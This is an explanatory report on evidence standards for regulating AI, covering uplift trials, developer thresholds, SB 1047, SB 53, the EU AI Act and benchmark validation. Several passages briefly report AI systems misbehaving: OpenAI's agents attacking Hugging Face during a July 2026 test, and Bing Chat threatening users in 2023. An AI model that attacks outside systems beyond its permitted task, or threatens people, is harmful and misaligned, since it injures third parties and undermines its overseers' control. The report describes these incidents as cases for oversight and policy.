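As models improved, Anthropic moved its tests from novices to experts. In a trial described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), 33 biologists with doctorates worked on plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

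Those scores give a ratio of about 1.7. Experts without AI already scored 0.37, so even perfect plans would have raised the ratio only to 2.7 (own calculations), below the 2.8 limit from the Opus 4 trial. A developer testing experts therefore needs a different criterion, such as whether the plans contain fewer fatal errors.

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

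The two statements about Mythos 5 are compatible, because a model could save a capable group a great deal of time on known methods without enabling it to produce a new weapon. But whether the model crosses the threshold depends heavily on how Anthropic words it. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the threshold for the level above ASL-3 at the ability to "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, for example by greatly speeding up existing processes. The finding about Mythos 5 seems close to that description, although the two texts do not refer to exactly the same attackers or degree of help.

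Anthropic had also revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card, saying the change would better match the danger it was concerned about. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, and the timing does not show that it altered the verdict. But outsiders can trust such a verdict more if the developer applies both the old and new wording to the next model and publishes both results. The question will keep coming up because Anthropic releases new models often. By September it had replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, and Anthropic (2026) lists a separate system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month.

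On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. By 1 September, it had classified Astra as its first model at that level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

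In biology, by contrast, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High without claiming to have shown that it met the definition. One likely reason is that developers can test cyberattacks much more directly. By July 2025, OpenAI was running models against simulated computer networks, up to 30 times in each of several configurations, and none could complete the simulated attacks without being given part of the solution. A model that succeeds in such a test has carried out most of the dangerous task itself, whereas after a high score on a biology test, someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

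### The cost of the precautions

The developers could act on weak evidence in 2025 largely because their safeguards interfered little with ordinary use. Anthropic's main measure was a set of classifiers that blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to use a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate requests by mistake. It could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocks, so that they hindered researchers less. Under the expected-loss rule, even a fairly small probability of danger can justify such a measure.

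Protecting the model's weights took more work. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. In its policy, Anthropic estimated that this level of security would need roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. It later described the overall cost of ASL-3 as reasonable but gave no figure.

OpenAI's precautions with Astra were more expensive. According to *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, so unclear capability results were only part of the reason. Still, the delays show that a developer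 will sometimes accept a commercial cost before it has a final answer, at least when a recent incident has made the danger concrete.

Provisional safeguards tend to stay in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4 after further tests, but by the time a long study could clear one model, the company was selling a more capable one that needed its own assessment. Developers should therefore expect to maintain a precaution for years, even if they intend it to last only until better evidence arrives.

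In each case, the developer chose the threshold, ran or commissioned most of the tests and decided what counted as close. None of the three companies published a probability that its model had crossed the threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether they were equally cautious about easy and difficult safeguards. The record suggests that they may not have been. Anthropic treated doubt about Opus 4 as a reason to add filters it had already developed, but it changed its rule when doubt about higher thresholds could have required security that no company can yet provide.

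## How much evidence should the law require before AI is regulated?

How much evidence a law needs depends largely on what it makes developers do. Many people on both sides of the dispute accept weak evidence as grounds for making companies test their models and publish the results, but they usually want much stronger evidence before a government blocks a release. The hardest cases fall between these two, such as SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

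### The case against SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. A developer with unclear test results would therefore have had to decide, under threat of liability, whether the risk was unreasonable.

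In a letter of 7 August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, urged Wiener to set the bill aside (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations needed to tell with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm". The bill nevertheless based their liability on future guidance about this. She also saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people.

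Her point about measurement has held up well, since evaluators still haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as dangerous. Her point about harm is weaker, because the only direct evidence of AI-assisted mass casualties would be an attack. In 2024 she could fairly have said that there was little evidence of dangerous ability either, as the studies by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant uplift. Since then, researchers have found large effects on written tasks and an unclear effect on laboratory work. Legislators therefore now have some evidence of ability to weigh, whereas requiring evidence of harm would mean waiting until an attack had happened.

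Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that innovation and public safety were complementary. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointing out that it did not create a licensing regime. The bill's opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

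In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any state law to be "based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting.

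These are reasonable criticisms of the bill's design. But Newsom did not say what evidence would have been enough, so his message gave legislators little help deciding when a stricter law would be justified. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary commitments.

### Probabilities as grounds for restriction

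Some critics of strict rules object to the risk estimates behind them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

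That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions does not show whether they can estimate the risk of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good except that they never give a figure below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with a common scoring rule would take about 100 million forecasts, assuming the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough (own calculation), but that is still far more than anyone could collect about rare disasters.

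Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on those who want restrictions. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

The argument is strongest against estimates of extinction. It applies only partly to biological misuse, because Righetti had data on epidemic deaths and the number of trained people, but very little on willingness to attack. Governments that reject the estimates still have no neutral option, because the consequences of leaving AI unrestricted are just as hard to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a kind of judgement they distrust in others. Their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk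 is negligible does not depend on that claim.

### Regulation that produces evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent people from collecting that evidence. It also argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat system threatened users in 2023. Researchers also learn less about harms that are hard to measure, and a good safety record can hide the risk of a rare disaster, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful launches.

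Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue the opposite for process rules, because these help produce the missing knowledge.

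They list 15 goals for regulators, including registering the most advanced models, requiring independent risk assessments and incident reports, protecting whistleblowers, and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, they credited the EU with fully achieving nine of the goals and partly achieving five. They credited the United States with achieving one, by creating a government AI safety institute, and with proposing partial versions of two others.

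The distinction is useful, but a process rule can still be expensive or restrictive. For example, requiring independent testing could delay a release if there are too few testers. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of unnecessary registration practically negligible, which is plausible for registration but less so for a full outside assessment of every model.

However, information can be worth a considerable cost. In the earlier expected-loss example, perfect information about one model was worth $0.9 billion a year. Reporting duties that supplied a tenth of that value would justify compliance costs of up to $90 million a year (own calculation).

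Developers may also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers to act. That is a good answer to the claim that one rule inevitably leads to another, but a company that expects damaging reports would still have a reason to oppose the duties.

### Marginal risk as a test

A third position is that policymakers should both follow the evidence and speed up its production. Casper and colleagues quote an early version of this position from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. In that version, only "highly committal" policies would require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague because nobody could say when researchers had reached them.

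Supporters of this position have since made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. On these points they now largely agree with Casper and colleagues.

They also want researchers to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. Uplift trials are designed to measure part of it. This focus keeps policymakers from blaming AI for dangers that already existed. It can also lead them to measures that reduce both existing dangers and those AI adds, such as controls on suppliers of biological materials.

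Marginal risk is less useful as a condition for acting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. Even Active Site's trial left it unclear whether AI doubled novices' success on the core tasks. Legislators could wait indefinitely unless they say in advance what result would count as understanding the risk.

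The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose novices have a 5% chance of success with the internet alone, 14% with the AI models already available and 15% with a new model. The new model adds ten percentage points compared with the internet but only one compared with existing models (own illustration). The comparison with the internet is the better guide to whether the industry needs rules, while the comparison with existing models is more relevant to whether holding back this one model would protect anyone. A developer that compared every release only with existing models could keep reporting a small marginal risk even as the total risk grew.

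### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which promoted doubt about a danger and then used it as a reason to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the source of three similar-sounding statements. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom, and the third from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change.

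History shows that a company can know much more about a harm than the public does. Fossil-fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports predicted severe harm. AI research has conflicts of interest too. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* has 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later acknowledged that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

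But similar words are weak evidence of similar motives, since people who sincerely find the evidence thin would say much the same thing. If companies facing regulation ask for more evidence whether or not their products are dangerous, we can learn nothing about the danger from the request. The examples are also one-sided. The warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all proved right, and a fair comparison would include warnings that proved exaggerated.

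The comparison with tobacco is weakest for harms that nobody has yet seen. By 1965, researchers had extensive data on deaths among smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence of a harm already under way. There is no similar record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Ozone depletion is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted it before they detected it. However, they based that prediction on atmospheric chemistry, while the risk of an attack depends partly on human intentions, which no comparable theory can predict.

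AI developers have also been more open about possible dangers than tobacco companies were. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they could not rule out their models giving dangerous help to novices, and an industry body helped fund Active Site's trial. Developers may still withhold unfavourable results, and a warning about a model's power can serve as advertising. But the uncertainty in Active Site's trial came mainly from having only nine successful participants, rather than from concealment.

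Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because demanding good evidence is sensible when a restriction would be expensive and the likely harm small. The tobacco case better supports mandatory disclosure. If a company knows more than the public, making it publish its results is useful whether they are alarming or reassuring.

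### The costs of precaution

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. On this scale, voluntary testing before release ranks low, while a licensing system for new models ranks much higher.

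They worry that such controls would keep expanding. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that relied on keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them might therefore move from restricting a few hosted models to restricting open-weight models and even research.

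Their historical examples include US controls on encryption software. The government feared that encryption would help criminals, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. In 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised sharing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

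These cases show that governments can overreact but can also correct the mistake. How hard that is depends on the measure. Legislators can repeal a reporting duty fairly easily, whereas a licensing agency might acquire staff and supporters who resist its abolition. Waiting can also have irreversible consequences if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. These measures overlap with RAND's strategy, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of this so far. A government that rejected restrictions in favor of resilience and then failed to build it would have neither. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also treat reducing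 uncertainty as a major policy goal, so their position on reporting duties is close to that of Casper and colleagues.

### The laws that passed

Legislators have mostly required companies to provide information, without setting a capability level at which a model is too dangerous to release. They leave developers to set most capability thresholds. They use easily measured proxies, mainly training compute and revenue, to decide which companies a law covers.

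The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

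California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations. Developers above that line with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law took effect in January 2026.

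Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it relied on compute and cost, yet SB 53 relies on compute and revenue. These proxies matter less in SB 53 because a company that exceeds the thresholds mainly has to report on its work, while SB 1047 would also have restricted what it could release. Some critics think California gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry successfully lobbied to weaken the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions.

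SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois has enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

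Newsom's criticism of compute thresholds would still be a strong objection to a law that banned models above a certain size. For reporting duties, though, Casper and colleagues argue that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Including a harmless model creates some extra paperwork, but missing a small, specialised and dangerous one could be much worse. A revenue threshold spares small companies that cannot easily afford compliance staff, but it has a similar weakness because a small company could publish a capable open-weight model.

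Regular updates can reduce these problems. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU Act. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend any needed changes to SB 53's definitions each year.

### Inconclusive results under each law

Under SB 53, what a developer must do after an unclear test result depends on its own framework. If the framework requires stricter safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the developer is legally required to apply them. Where the framework leaves the decision to the company's judgement, the law leaves it there too.

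A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not secretly. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented a small trial with no significant effect as proof of safety might break this rule, while one that reported the full confidence interval would have a much stronger defense.

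The EU deals with uncertainty more directly in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and add a "safety margin". The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, improvements to the model after testing, and people getting around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable under these criteria, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

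Uncertainty should make a signatory more cautious, but the Code doesn't specify how large the safety margin must be, so two developers with the same data could reach opposite decisions. The Commission could challenge the more lenient decision, but it would need enough expertise to explain why the margin was too small.

New York and Illinois take an approach similar to California's, so the response to an unclear capability result there also depends on the developer's framework. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. These deadlines do not help with an inconclusive test, because a developer that merely cannot rule out a danger has no incident to report.

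Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by giving future lawmakers better information. But Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Without these changes, officials have little means of checking a company's risk assessment. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

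### Enforcement after an incident

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener considers the omission a mistake. One likely reason the law did not apply is that most of its definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

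California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of an investigation, and his office said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

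Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes these demands without mentioning SB 53. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. The court has not yet ruled.

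A lawsuit of this kind does not require a capability threshold, because the court can examine what happened and what the company should have foreseen. But such a lawsuit can discourage companies from recording dangers. Bonta, for example, cites OpenAI's past warnings about cyberattacks and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Casper and colleagues had warned of this effect, noting that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing because an opponent could use the documents in court. Compulsory reporting can counter that incentive by making it legally risky to leave a danger out.

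Liability is also a poor substitute for precautions against a deliberate epidemic. At the US government's value of $8.75 million per life, 10,000 deaths would amount to $87.5 billion (own calculation), which is more than most companies could pay.

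## How can testing deliver evidence in time for decisions?

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but Active Site's laboratory trial took four people more than a year. In February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, METR published a post on the trial's lessons by Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial. He argues that trials can still inform decisions if researchers run them on a separate schedule instead of running one for every release.

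### Trials twice a year, with benchmarks in between

Righetti proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, each covering several recent models. The results would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do in a laboratory. A developer that finished a model between trials would run the benchmarks and use the latest trial to interpret the scores. If the next trial revealed more danger than the scores had suggested, the developer would tighten the model's safeguards.

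Because of that last step, Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can largely reverse, and to periods when a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

Even twice-yearly trials would produce slightly dated evidence. If the laboratory work took two months and the analysis another two, the newest results would always cover models chosen four to ten months earlier (own calculation). Where decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. It would also have to keep recruiting people for the internet group, because search engines and novices' habits change.

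The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial can be cheaper than a benchmark. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark at little cost, but this advantage shrinks when models beat the experts on it within months. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. These staff have to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit participants, teach them to use new models, and search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice.

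### Validating a benchmark

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the outcome they care about, such as death, takes years to observe. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, an earlier or cheaper sign that they expect to predict the outcome. But a surrogate can be badly misleading. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) reports that the drugs flecainide and encainide reduced minor irregularities in patients' heartbeats but increased deaths.

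Righetti's proposal uses benchmark scores as a surrogate for laboratory success, which is itself a surrogate for the ability to cause harm. As *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains, randomisation can show that AI caused a difference in the measured result, but not that this result represents what people care about. More trials of the same kind would therefore validate only the link between benchmarks and laboratory success.

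In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out what data such a link requires. He studies when a company can change an AI product based on offline tests, without an experiment on users. In medicine, a marker can correlate with survival across patients and still fail to predict whether a treatment improves survival. The same could happen with novices. Those who answer more written questions correctly with AI might also do better in the laboratory, perhaps because they are more able. That would not show that a model with a higher benchmark score helps novices more.

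Researchers therefore need both a benchmark score and a measured laboratory effect for each of several models. SecureBio plans to match benchmark questions with the points where a model helped participants. This could improve the questions, but it would not replace the comparison across models.

Collecting enough results could take years. Suppose each trial provides one pair of numbers, and after two years the first four pairs have a correlation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to almost 1, so the benchmark could still be useless or even misleading. With ten pairs, after five years, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95 (own calculations).

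Noise in the trials makes the relationship between benchmark results and real effects look weaker than it is. In an example from Schultzberg, the true effects on the offline test explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users, but measurement noise reduces the observed figure to 24%. Active Site's estimate for cell culture has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points. If the true effects of different models varied by a similar amount, noise in the trials alone would halve the share of variation that a benchmark appeared to explain (own calculations). Analysts can correct for known noise, but the correction is unreliable with only a few trials.

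Testing several models separately in each trial would speed up the work. Participants in Active Site's trial could use models from three companies, so the results don't show which model helped most. Righetti notes that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, but comparing models requires a separate group for each. Three AI groups and one internet group of the original size would need about 306 people, twice as many as in the original trial (own calculation). Including an older, weaker model would help too, because a relationship is easier to see across a wide range of scores. It would also show whether novices were succeeding more often because the models had improved or because people had learned to use them better.

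### How a new model could break the link

Past trials predict the effect of a new model only if the model resembles those already tested. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. It could fail if a developer trained a model on questions like those in the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it more useful in the laboratory. It could also fail if a new model were better at interpreting a novice's confused question or photograph, which could make it more helpful in the laboratory without raising its score.

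Safeguards can distort the scores too. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its benchmarks, so it corrects the scores for refusals. Someone who read the raw scores could underestimate a model's capabilities, which would matter if an attacker got around the safeguards.

The link between test scores and how much a model helps novices can also break without anyone noticing. If developers ran trials only on models with worrying scores, nobody would learn about a model that scored low but helped novices a great deal. Schultzberg proposes choosing some cases at random for a full experiment, even when the cheap test seems conclusive. Righetti's fixed schedule partly achieves this because the trials take place regardless of scores, but the organisers would also have to include some models without the highest scores.

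Schultzberg tried his method on 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy. The proxy measure predicted the real outcome so poorly that, under his rule, every case needed a full experiment. Collecting as many results in biology would take about 30 years at six models a year (own calculation). For the foreseeable future, benchmarks can help choose which models need a trial soonest, but they cannot replace the trial. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) recommends similar staged testing for medical AI, modelled on the phases of drug trials.

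### Trials with experts and teams

Active Site tested only whether AI helps novices with standard laboratory work. Developers' higher thresholds concern more capable attackers and new kinds of weapon, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps people with advanced training. Righetti's own risk estimate assumes that AI would double the success rate of people with doctorates, which no laboratory trial has tested.

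Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and studying them in teams reduces the number of independent observations. Suppose 60 experts take part, half of them with AI, and AI improves their results by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. If they work alone, a one-sided test has about a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Teams of three would leave only ten teams in each group, and the chance of detecting an effect of the same size on team results would fall to about 53% (own calculations).

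A fair comparison group is also hard to find. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The interviewees' difficulties, as summarised in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, included fast-changing models, users' unequal skill with AI and shifting baselines. A biologist who uses AI every day may work unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate AI's measured benefit. Paskov and colleagues describe emerging solutions such as standardised task libraries, which could save each new team from designing its own tasks.

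Success is also harder to define. Assessors can check whether a novice has kept cells alive, but new research has no established answer to compare with. A panel can judge whether a plan looks promising, but only laboratory work would show whether it succeeds. On standard tasks, many experts would succeed without AI, so the researchers would need to measure time taken or failed attempts instead.

The *Principles and Guidelines* warn that people can get faster without becoming more skilled, so speed should not be taken as evidence of learning. For misuse, however, the time saved matters in itself. Righetti's risk model assumes that half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Under that assumption, halving the effort would double the number who persist (own calculation).

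Oversight is the most delicate part, because a study of whether AI helps experts design new weapons could produce dangerous knowledge. Researchers would have to use harmless substitutes and agree beforehand on who may stop the work and who may see the results. Righetti thinks these problems are solvable but recommends starting pilots now, because the methods will need several attempts.

### Rules written before the results

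Righetti wants researchers to spend less time proving that current models are safe and more time working out how to recognise a dangerous one. A decision rule does this by specifying in advance which action would follow each result. The table lists a response to each answer from the three-way rule, again with an illustrative harm level of 10 percentage points, and includes a row for a failed trial.

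| Trial result | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval is below 10 points | Consider lighter safeguards for the tested models |
| The interval includes 10 points | Keep the precautionary safeguards and pay for a larger trial |
| The whole interval is above 10 points | Limit the relevant abilities to vetted users within 30 days |
| Very few people succeed in either group, or many in the internet group use AI | Treat the result as inconclusive and keep the precautionary safeguards |

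The last row matters because a company that dislikes a result can always find faults in the trial. If the rule lists in advance the faults that would invalidate a trial, the company cannot invent new ones afterwards. The rule should also set a deadline and keep the precautionary safeguards in place if no result arrives by then.

Developers currently write most of these rules themselves. It would be better if a public body chose the harm level, since the public would suffer most of the harm. The researchers would choose the statistical method, and the developer would commit to the response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety, but readers can check this criticism against the published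 frameworks.

A rule for interpreting test results can limit reinterpretation even if it is not binding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a developer that registers its interpretation of a test with an outside body. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the ability and would lead to further tests. The developer could later change this interpretation but would have to explain why.

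Forecasters can also set out in advance what a result would mean. If a future trial finds the fivefold uplift that Parry and colleagues asked about, developers can compare their own interpretation with the earlier forecasts.

A rule is useful only if the developer can carry out the promised response. Righetti distinguishes the date a company must start building a safeguard from the date it must work reliably. He thinks recent filters for biological and chemical misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a trial to show it needed such a filter would have to leave the model unprotected or delay its release while engineers built one.

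Early use also lets developers find weaknesses and adjust the filters to block fewer harmless scientific questions. Anthropic gave similar reasons for adopting ASL-3 safeguards early. However, some companies will build safeguards they never need.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed its rule if they do not know how it ran the tests. STREAM lists 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, in six groups: the threat, test construction, elicitation, model performance, comparison scores and interpretation. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. STREAM's developers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

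STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws. The current version does not cover uplift trials, apart from preliminary guidance in an appendix.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all of which companies had written before the standard existed. Because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, the comparison counts 23. Sixteen of these were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven.

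| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports included a sample benchmark question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the test results to reach an overall conclusion.

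Such omissions can hide real changes in ability. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the VCT, in an easier format with a single correct answer, and reported a score of 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. In SecureBio's standard format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first comparison alone would suggest that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

Reed and colleagues also wrote the STREAM standard, and they acknowledge that applying it takes judgement. However, they gave the companies a chance to object before completing their assessments. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report was probably worse. Three searches found no STREAM check of reports from 2026, so it is unclear whether disclosure has improved since the standard appeared.

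### Who could run the trials

Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool money for more large trials, or that government AI institutes could run them. He recommends Active Site, which has experience with a large trial, but he also advertises its vacancies, so he is not a neutral judge of who should do the work.

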